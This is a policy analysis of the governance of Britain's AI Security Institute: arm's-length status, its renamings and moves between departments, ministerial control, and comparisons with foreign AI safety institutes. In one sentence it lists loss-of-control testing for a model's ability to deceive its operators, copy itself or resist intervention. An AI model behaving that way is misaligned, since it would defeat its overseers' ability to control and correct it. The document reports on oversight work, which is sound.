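# Arm's-length status for government AI safety institutes: independence, developers' trust and specialist hiring

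## AI safety institutes, ministries and arm's-length bodies

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three belong to government, do technical work on the safety of the most advanced models, and have no regulatory powers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that had something similar by November 2026.

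Most of these institutes sit inside a ministry or an existing agency. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) moved in July 2026 to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Since at least 2024, some people have suggested making AISI an arm's-length body, which is a public body that works without day-to-day direction by ministers, though a minister usually answers for it in Parliament. Supporters expect AI companies to trust such a body more, outsiders to think it fairer, and specialists to join it more readily.

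### Testing, research and advice

AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Evaluation is the main function, and its most valuable form is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before release.

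For a test of this kind, a developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general-purpose models) first gives the institute access to a model that the public cannot yet use. The institute's researchers then set the model tasks designed to reveal dangerous abilities, or test its safeguards by attacking them. In cyber security they use capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and longer simulations of multi-step attacks. In 2026 the AI Security Institute ran both on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. The 2023 document also set out plans for tests in three areas besides misuse: harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of a system's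 safeguards, and loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

Developers can use the findings to repair a model before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also publishes some results, as in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of testing. But developers can release a model whatever AISI finds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that AISI was "not a regulator", would not label any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

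Ministers are the other main audience. In September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, used a figure from AISI's tests when he told the House of Commons that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A month later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he also gave the institute a significant part in shaping technical standards, a job that Araujo and colleagues had already counted among the core functions of the first institutes.

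The 2023 document gave two reasons for governments to run tests when the companies already run their own. The first was that outsiders had no way to verify the companies' results, which calls for a tester independent of commercial pressure. The second was that some tests concern weapons and national security, and so need knowledge that only governments hold. The tester therefore needs ties to the secret parts of the state, even if it is outside the ministry.

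### What an institute cannot supply for itself

Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but before then only the developer can grant access. No law in Britain requires it to, so access is voluntary and the developer can stop granting it. The AI Security Institute says its close collaborations with developers also give it privileged access to their approaches to building their systems, which a tester could hardly work out from outside.

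In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an American official's explanation, "because they're American companies", and reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the administration then changed its mind, and AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI had no legal recourse during the interruption. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it relies on the companies' goodwill, and only legislation would change that.

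The second scarce resource is skilled staff. Someone has to design a test that a model won't pass or fail for irrelevant reasons, run it in the days or weeks before a release, and judge what the result means. Developers want to hire most of the people who can do this. AISI has more than a hundred technical staff and £66 million a year, and one of its research directors came from Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's "most critical asset" and note that it has attracted them despite paying less than the private sector.

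### The ladder of British organisational forms

The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* classifies British public bodies by how much freedom from ministerial control each needs to do its job. The three arm's-length forms are the executive agency, the non-departmental public body and the non-ministerial department. An ordinary unit inside a department is less independent than any of these. The statutory office holder, a single person with a public function, is somewhat separate from this ranking.

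| Form | Example | Who employs the staff | Who answers to Parliament | Is an act necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department | Government Digital Service, the team behind the GOV.UK website | The Crown (civil servants) | The department's minister | No |
| Executive agency | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency | The Crown (civil servants) | The department's minister | No, though some agencies have one |
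| Non-departmental public body | Environment Agency | The body itself (public servants) | A minister in the sponsor department | No; a royal charter or registration as a company can serve |
| Non-ministerial department | Food Standards Agency | The Crown (civil servants) | Usually a minister; a few report directly | No; the prime minister can create one |
| Statutory office holder | National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records | The office, or a department that lends civil servants | A minister, or the office holder if Parliament created the post | Usually; some posts rest on a royal order instead |

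A minister can create a unit at will, and most units last less than three years. AISI is older than that but is still only a unit. The minister answers for it, as Narayan did in his statement on 7 September 2026. On the same day the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, wrote to AISI's director to press for a meeting it had requested in July. The request was not confirmed until that week.

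An executive agency has its own chief executive and publishes its own accounts, but it is legally part of its department, so a contract with the agency is a contract with the department. The handbook also reserves this form for carrying out a department's executive functions, as distinct from giving policy advice. Telling ministers what a new model can do, and what this might mean for the country, fits that description less well than licensing drivers does.

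People who speak of arm's length in the strong sense usually mean the non-departmental public body. Sir Leo Pliatsky coined the term in a 1980 report, and *Public Bodies* (2006), a later guide for departments, adopted his qualified definition of a body that works "to a greater or lesser extent" at arm's length from ministers. Such a body normally has its own legal personality, so it can sign contracts and employ people in its own name. Ministers still set its strategic framework, and one of them still answers for it. Its staff are generally not civil servants. Three older bodies of this type do employ civil servants, but the handbook treats them as exceptions and tells departments not to create more.

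A non-ministerial department has more independence from ministers, but its staff are again civil servants. It is a department in its own right without a minister at its head, for matters where direct political oversight seems unnecessary or inappropriate. The Cabinet Office regards it as only rarely the best choice for a new body, partly because its accountability to Parliament can be thin. A body can therefore gain independence from ministers without its staff changing employer, and its staff can change employer while it still answers to the same minister.

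Expert committees show that advice can be independent even when the body giving it sits within a department, although they have no laboratories or large engineering staffs. The department pays for the committee and lends it civil servants as a secretariat, but the members are outside specialists and, according to the handbook, their advice is politically independent.

An arm's-length body is not easy to create, even when it needs no act of Parliament. Departments should treat a new one as a last resort, and *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* requires formal approval from Cabinet Office ministers and from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, before any announcement. The official category of arm's-length bodies is also potentially arbitrary, according to *Public bodies*, an explainer by the Institute for Government,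 a London think tank. It gives the example of Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces. That body's accounts described it as an executive agency by 2015, but the Cabinet Office's data did not list it as one until 2020, apparently without any major change in how it worked.

The US and the EU have rough counterparts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is an agency of the Department of Commerce and so roughly like a British executive agency. Acts of Congress place independent agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outside the cabinet departments. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. The nearest European equivalent of a non-departmental public body is a decentralised agency such as the European Medicines Agency, which has its own legal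 personality.

### Distance, statutory footing and regulatory power

Proposals to make an AI safety institute "independent" often combine three changes. The first is distance from ministers, meaning freedom from their day-to-day direction. The second is a statutory footing, meaning that legislation establishes the body or sets its duties or powers, so ministers cannot change these alone. The third is regulatory power, the legal ability to set or enforce rules. Some British government bodies have only one of the three, and there are examples of each.

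The British Council, which promotes British culture and the English language abroad, is at arm's length from government. The government's guidance page, *Public bodies*, lists it as a non-departmental public body. It operates under a royal charter rather than an act of Parliament, and it does not regulate anyone.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which collects blood and matches organs to patients, has a statutory footing but no rules to enforce on others. It is a special health authority, which the health secretary creates by an order under the National Health Service Act 2006. The health secretary also controls what such authorities do, so the statute gives them no distance from ministers. Their footing is also weaker than that of a body set up by an act, because a minister can replace an order more easily than an act. How independent and secure a statutory body is therefore depends largely on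 what the act fixes.

The Investment Security Unit has regulatory power even though it is an ordinary unit in a government department. Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* explains that it administers the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the government block company takeovers on security grounds. Few regulators have a stronger power. *Machinery of Government changes* sets out the reorganisation of July 2026, in which the prime minister simply moved the unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Power over companies has to come from an act, but this act gives the power to a minister, and civil servants use it on the minister's behalf. The unit has no separate legal existence, so the act does not protect it.

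Most well-known regulators combine arm's-length status, a statutory basis and regulatory powers, which may be why people treat the three as one. The energy regulator Ofgem, for example, is a non-ministerial department with duties and enforcement powers in legislation. The National Data Guardian has statutory independence from the health department but no regulatory powers, and AISI has none of the three.

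The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, described two reported aims of the AI bill the government was then drafting. The bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal obligations and make AISI an arm's-length body. Parliament could do either without the other. It could also give AISI a legal right to examine models while leaving it in the Cabinet Office. Arm's-length status doesn't include that right, so if AISI gained only the status, it would still have to ask developers for access.

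### Three claims for arm's-length status

The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended giving AISI a statutory footing and more distance from government, but opposed giving it regulatory power, arguing that a regulator would lose the industry's trust. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body for technology policy, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the paper blamed this for the Centre's loss of effectiveness. Three claims about how arm's-length status would help an AI safety institute come from this paper and the general official case for arm's-length bodies.

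The first is that developers would share more. The Tony Blair Institute considered operational freedom and limited political control important for a "collaborative and productive relationship with industry". Presumably, a company handing over an unreleased model, or an account of how it built one, worries less about where the information will go if the recipient does not take orders from a minister with legislation to pass or press criticism to answer. The claim is about developers' willingness to share, since the legal position would not change.

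The second claim is that the institute would look neutral to rival developers, other governments and the public. The Cabinet Office's criteria for giving an advisory body arm's-length status include the risk to its advice from "the perception of a loss of independence", meaning a suspicion that the home department has interfered. Araujo and colleagues report a further concern among critics, that AI safety institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. Arm's-length status would not in itself distance an institute from developers, so the claim has to specify whose influence outsiders have in mind.

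The third claim is about hiring. The Institute for Government writes that separating a function from a central department can help a body recruit and develop specialist knowledge that a general department might lose. Pay would be part of the reason. Civil servants have broadly comparable grades and salaries across departments, whereas a non-departmental public body hires people on its own contracts, and what it offers varies more. The claim therefore depends on the type of arm's-length body, because executive agencies and non-ministerial departments are also arm's-length bodies, but their staff remain civil servants.

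## Where governments have put their AI safety institutes

Since 2023 Britain's institute has had four names and two host departments, and ministers made each change without legislation. It came closest to a legal basis of its own in late 2024, when the government announced a bill that would have made it an arm's-length body. Ministers never brought the bill to Parliament, and in July 2026 a new prime minister moved the institute to the centre of government instead. Most other countries have also put their institutes inside an existing ministry, agency or research body.

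### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak's government created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, calls the taskforce a "government start-up" and recounts its first months. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. In September the taskforce published its first progress report and changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

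The taskforce did safety research and evaluations, but it also had to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. Only the research and evaluations went to the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced on 26 October 2023. The rest stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as ordinary policy work. The institute's staff were therefore separate from the officials who promoted AI, although both reported to the same secretary of state.

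That secretary of state was Michelle Donelan. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) described the institute as a "more permanent structure" than the taskforce. That permanence depended on ministers' support, because the institute's founding document, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that November, was a policy paper. Ministers present such papers to Parliament to explain their plans. Parliament doesn't have to vote on them, and a later minister can change the policy without its approval.

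Donelan also argued in her letter that the state should do this work because governments had to understand the technology better before they could make effective policy on it. Neither this reason nor the need to check companies' results and run national security tests requires an arm's-length institute. If anything, the need to inform policy is a reason to keep the testers near policymakers.

### The plan for an arm's-length body

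Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, was expected to introduce an AI bill in that month's King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned legislation. According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government pulled the bill at the last minute and did not disclose why. In a February 2025 statement, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 3rd February 2025* (2025), ministers still said they had announced binding requirements in the King's Speech.

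In September 2024, when AISI's future was still undecided, a Tony Blair Institute paper recommended making it a statutory, non-regulatory body at arm's length from government. Under its proposal, developers would remain responsible for the safety of their models, private assessors could do much of the checking, and AISI would mainly develop the methods and standards that made the checks meaningful. AISI would also have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators and the public while protecting trade secrets, and it would have to publish more about its funding and spending.

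The paper compared AISI with Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the American standards agency NIST, which have both earned respect through technical expertise without regulating anyone. NIST is an awkward model for independence because it is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its reputation suggests that a technical body can win industry's respect from inside a ministry, at least when it has a long time to do so and a fairly uncontroversial subject.

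The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit by September 2024. The paper argued that the centre had lost effectiveness because it was never given independence, and urged ministers not to repeat the mistake with AISI.

But it did not measure the centre's effectiveness or compare the lack of independence with other possible causes, such as ministers losing interest. AISI's later history also counts against a strong version of the claim. Ministers promised AISI independence too and did not deliver it, yet Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged in November 2026 that the institute had been "highly effective" over its first three years. The centre's history is better evidence for a weaker point, which is that independence can lapse very easily when it is only promised, because nobody has to repeal anything.

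Two months after the paper, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, adopted part of its recommendation. He told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements with developers were working, but that a bill would make them legally binding and turn AISI, then an ordinary division of DSIT (a directorate), into an arm's-length body. His reason was that the change would give AISI "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, which reposts part of the newspaper's report.

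The Tony Blair Institute wanted independence mainly to protect a good working relationship with industry, whereas Kyle spoke of serving citizens. He did not say who might otherwise prevent AISI from doing so. Arm's-length status would help if he meant ministers, but much less if he meant developers, because AISI would still depend on them for access.

Tech Monitor reported that Kyle also confirmed Britain would legislate on AI risks in 2025, but that year ended without a bill.

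In December Kyle told lawmakers again that AISI would be put at arm's length. He also reassured developers. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that the bill would turn the voluntary framework into law without tightening the conditions for safety testing.

The government made the same commitment in its written response to MPs, which Parliament published on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report*. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and would consult on proposals shortly. It would also put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role with AI developers". So even under the most definite version of the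 government's plan, AISI would have kept cooperating with developers by consent.

### How the plan lapsed

Ministers then stopped repeating the promise. The February statement on the King's Speech still mentioned legislation to strengthen AISI's role, but not arm's-length status. The same month, Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute and, in his parliamentary statement, presented the new name as part of safeguarding national security. The Tony Blair Institute had advised against describing AISI's role solely in terms of national security.

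In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. That October a peer asked whether the institute might take on binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, described its commitment to rigorous scientific research on serious risks. Both questions were about powers, so a minister could have answered no to either and still planned an arm's-length body, but neither minister mentioned such a plan.

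People outside government noticed the delay. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, reminded the government that Kyle had once promised to make the leading laboratories release their safety data. More than 100 parliamentarians joined a campaign for stricter rules, organised by the advocacy group Control AI. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the campaign urged Starmer to resist pressure from the United States, where the White House had long opposed strict regulation of AI. That appeal shows what the campaigners thought was holding the government back, but it isn't direct evidence of why ministers changed course.

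On 16 July 2026, days before DSIT's abolition, a peer complained in the House of Lords that AISI had no power to compel companies to engage with it, and asked when regulation would come. The minister promised a bill on regulation for growth, but no AI bill. She said the government would legislate "where we need to" and otherwise preferred rules specific to each setting in which people use AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

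This preference explains why ministers might drop binding requirements on developers, but not why they would drop AISI's independence, which would have placed no burden on the companies. The government could even have made AISI independent without an act, for instance by royal charter. Most likely, independence was a minor part of a bill whose main part had become unwelcome, and no one separated the two.

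In September 2026, the Commons business committee wrote to the minister for AI about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the government was examining how its "existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond and was considering the full range of possible interventions. That wording could cover a change in AISI's status, but the minister did not commit to any intervention.

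He was blunter at Labour's annual conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and its copyright law made training a leading model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the article, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training. The argument also concerns whether anyone may build such a system in Britain, whereas AISI mostly tests models that American companies have built elsewhere. Copyright law has no bearing on AISI's status.

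### The end of DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT when he appointed his first cabinet. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy and AISI went to the centre of government.

Even responsibility for AI was split across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) describes a letter from three ministers that gave the business department responsibility for AI growth, investment and infrastructure. The prime minister's office and the Treasury would share a new AI Economics Institute. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance would drive overall strategy, and *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (Civil Service World, 2026) names Ollie Ilott as the official in charge of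 it. Narayan would work in two departments and attend Cabinet.

The government's general reason was that technology is no longer a separate sector, so every department should deal with technology and innovation as part of its own work. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, called them "the foundation of all future industry, culture, and public service delivery" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Another minister, Baroness Anderson, told peers that the new arrangement would be more coherent and agile.

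The official reason for moving AISI was narrower and rather odd. *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, begins with the urgent need for civil servants to use more AI. "To deliver this step change", it continues, responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Ministers thus explained the 2026 move as part of a drive for adoption, which Sunak's government had deliberately left out of the institute's job in 2023, and gave no reason related to testing, access to models or independence.

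The same fact sheet announces a new arm's-length body, the OneGov Delivery Agency, which will run civil service recruitment and pensions, security vetting and the Government Car Service. So the government was willing to create arm's-length bodies that July, at least for routine services.

Most of the criticism was about the loss of a single technology department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop described DSIT as a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. It had brought related subjects together, business had welcomed it, and it had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Such a change can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, salary changes and lost productivity. Dunlop was particularly doubtful about the new arrangements for AI. DSIT could consider AI alongside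 other technologies and the government's digital strategy, whereas Narayan's responsibilities were now split between two departments, neither of which would host the Government Digital Service. She called the change a mistake, but said Burnham could limit its effects by making it clear who was responsible for what.

Others were harsher. Trade groups had warned before the announcement that abolishing DSIT would slow AISI's work. One peer in the Lords called the plan a "phenomenal waste of time". Another, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, which he equated with three generations of leading models. He asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum, and Anderson replied by pointing to Narayan's seat at the Cabinet table.

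DSIT had critics too. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring, slow progress and too much deference to American technology companies. The motive may also have been partly territorial. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports, from unnamed sources, that the idea began inside the Cabinet Office, which had lost its digital teams to DSIT in 2024. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials at the centre of government had resented losing them. If this account is right, the decision was about the digital teams, and AISI's new location was a side effect.

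There is little evidence so far of harm to AISI itself. Koopman found in September that some former DSIT staff still did not know where they would work, but did not say that any of them belonged to AISI. The institute moved as a unit and kept the minister who had overseen AI policy, which probably spared it much of the confusion. At the end of November, its website still described it as part of DSIT, four months after the department was abolished.

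The reorganisation would have affected an arm's-length body too. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes most public research funding, is a non-departmental public body created by an act of Parliament, and its sponsor department also changed from DSIT to the business department. Its duties and the employer of its staff stayed the same, and it kept its legal identity, which AISI never had. Anderson also confirmed to peers that its £9.22 billion budget would continue. The trade groups that feared for AISI's work also feared for UK Research and Innovation's, so they evidently did not think a statute would protect a body from months of distraction.

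### Cabinet Office or prime minister's office?

Official accounts differ on AISI's new home. The fact sheet names the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Anderson had told the Lords a day earlier that AISI would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC). The three ministers' letter in September also placed it there. In mid-November, the AI Security Institute's official government page described it as "part of the Cabinet Office" and did not mention the OPMC.

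The two descriptions are compatible. The OPMC brings together Number 10, a second prime ministerial office in Manchester called No.10 North, and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and the Cabinet. A team can therefore belong to the Cabinet Office and still work within the OPMC. It is correct to call the Cabinet Office AISI's host, and AISI appears to be in the part of it closest to the prime minister.

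Some of that closeness came through people. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. Burnham and Narayan both paid tribute to her in a joint announcement with the Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). AISI has no statute, so no act sets out how the government should choose its directors or on what grounds it can remove them.

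### Hosts in other countries

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares six institutes as they stood in about September 2024. It divides them into new bodies, such as the British and American ones, and older bodies that took on a new role, such as those of the EU and Singapore. The think tank expected new institutes to be faster and more flexible, and older ones to benefit from established processes and expertise. But even a new institute needed a host to employ its staff and pay its bills. The table adds Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024, and a French one from January 2025. The British entry describes the institute as of November 2026, and the others describe each body as its government set it up.

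| Institute | Host | Legal basis | Does it also regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) | Policy paper, 2023 | No |
| United States: AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Decision of the Department of Commerce | No |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission, in its directorate for communications and technology | Commission decision, 2024; the AI Act adds enforcement duties | Yes |
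| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision, 2024 | No |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University, under the communications and media authority | Government gave the role to an existing centre | No |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | Government programme with money from the 2024 budget | No |
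| France: national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Government decision, with no new legal entity | No |

The EU's AI Office is the only one of the seven that is a regulator or has duties set out in legislation. It is not at arm's length, because its staff work for the Commission, which also appoints its director. None of the seven is a statutory technical body that is independent of ministers and has no regulatory powers, which is what the Tony Blair Institute recommended for AISI. British ministers therefore had no foreign example to copy for the 2024 plan, and there is no record of how such a body deals with developers that could be used to judge the plan.

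The AI Office also shows that a secure legal basis does not guarantee quick specialist hiring. The Centre for Future Generations thought the office's legislative backing would make its funding stable, but was unimpressed by its start as a safety institute. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The American institute had hired a well-known researcher, Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety within 74 days, and the British taskforce had several prominent researchers within 81. The think tank said this was because the Commission had designed the office to enforce the AI Act and only later gave it the role of a safety institute. Counting days is a crude comparison, since the British taskforce was small and the office was a regulator with a whole act to implement.

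The US Department of Commerce set up its AI safety institute inside NIST without an act of Congress, and the commerce secretary named the first director in February 2024. The institute's funding for 2024–25 was only $10 million, and Congress sets NIST's budget each year. Before the November 2024 presidential election, the Centre for Future Generations warned that this left the institute exposed to short-term politics. The next administration kept the institute in NIST and did not need Congress's approval to rename it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

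Japan came nearest to arm's length by placing its institute in an existing body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Although the economy ministry oversees it, the agency is separate and has its own legal personality, much like a British non-departmental public body. Singapore's institute is in a university, although the authority above it regulates telecoms and media. A government that wants to give its institute some distance from ministers without legislation could copy either arrangement. The disadvantage is that the host's managers, who have other priorities, stand between the institute and the ministers it is supposed to advise.

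France moved in the other direction, towards the centre of government. In 2024 its national computer science institute and national testing laboratory opened an AI evaluation centre, which gave the work to researchers. INESIA, which followed in January 2025, brought both institutions together with the state's cyber security agency, under the secretariat that handles defence and security matters for the prime minister. Britain made a similar move a year and a half later.

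At least five of the seven have changed host, name or mandate, or began as something else. Britain's has changed all three, if the narrowing of the taskforce's job in 2023 counts as a change of mandate. The American body has a new name. The EU's AI Office and Singapore's centre took on the safety role after they were created, and France built its institute partly from an existing centre. The institutes' international network also now has a name without the word "safety". In July 2026 a British minister called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

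## How ministers control a public body, and how independence is measured

The British and American governments could rename and redirect their institutes without legislation because ministers control nearly everything about an ordinary government unit. They can choose and remove its head, set its budget, define its mandate, decide what it publishes, apply civil service staffing rules to it, and abolish it. Ministers have weaker versions of these six powers over an arm's-length body that Parliament has set up by statute, and how much weaker depends on the act.

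Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is a good comparison because the *Office of Communications Act 2002* covers most of the six in detail. Unlike AISI, Ofcom can fine companies, but the rules on its chair, money and staff do not depend on that power, so Parliament could write the same rules for a body that only tests and advises.

### The head and the budget

The head of a unit is usually a civil servant. Employment law gives that person some protection, but the government can move them to another post without publishing a reason.

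The American institute, CAISI, lost two directors between April and July 2026. The government hired Collin Burns as director in April and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays The Washington Post's account that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked for Anthropic, with which the Trump administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST then became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

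The secretary of state also appoints Ofcom's chair and other non-executive members, apart from one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under the act's schedule, however, the minister can remove the chair only for bankruptcy or similar financial trouble, a conflict of interest, misbehaviour, or being unable or unfit to do the job. Disagreeing with government policy is not a ground for removal. The minister must also announce the removal and give the chair a statement of reasons. The minister has less control over the choice of chief executive, whom the non-executives select subject to the minister's approval.

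Ministers keep the power to reappoint, though. The act sets no limit on the number of terms, so a chair who wants another has a reason not to annoy the minister. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found few clear dismissals among the heads of European regulators but many cases where a government declined to reappoint someone. In one British case, the Financial Times reported in 2000 a suspicion that ministers had not reappointed the head of the Office of Fair Trading because he refused to open politically inspired inquiries. Parliament could make such appointments itself, but in an OECD survey of regulators, summarised in Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, parliaments appointed the head in only 15% of cases.

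A minister can change how much of the department's budget goes to a unit within it. Ofcom instead charges fees, which it must set to cover the cost of the work they relate to, so a minister can't deprive it of funds by cutting a grant. The secretary of state can still give it grants with the Treasury's consent, and decides what happens to any surplus.

AISI could not easily copy this. Only Parliament could make developers pay a fee, and voluntary payments would make the institute dependent on the companies it tests. An arm's-length AISI would more likely live on a grant from its sponsor department. Similarly, 88% of the regulators in the OECD survey received their budgets one year at a time, which the survey's findings link to a higher risk of undue influence. Of the six means of control, money is probably the one that arm's-length status would loosen least for AISI.

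### The mandate and the renamings of 2025

A minister can change a unit's mandate by telling its staff to do something else. Both governments did so in 2025 and renamed their institutes at the same time.

Britain acted first, on 14 February, when Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Under his changes, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although its 2023 founding document had included bias among the societal harms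 it planned to test for.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that other DSIT programmes, including a competition for tools that reduce discrimination, would deal with bias. The letter also gives an example of direct ministerial control, as Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to lead the testing of models from any source, open or closed. He kept the more speculative subject of loss of control, writing that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this.

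Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of bias, unless the institute had done little work on bias before. The written mandate narrowed, but the practical effect may have been small.

Critics worried less about bias than might be expected. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the dangers of using advanced AI in defence. She feared that superficial checks, carried out in the name of security, would clear systems that were not ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", meaning distance from companies more than from ministers.

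On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, acting at President Trump's direction, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing.

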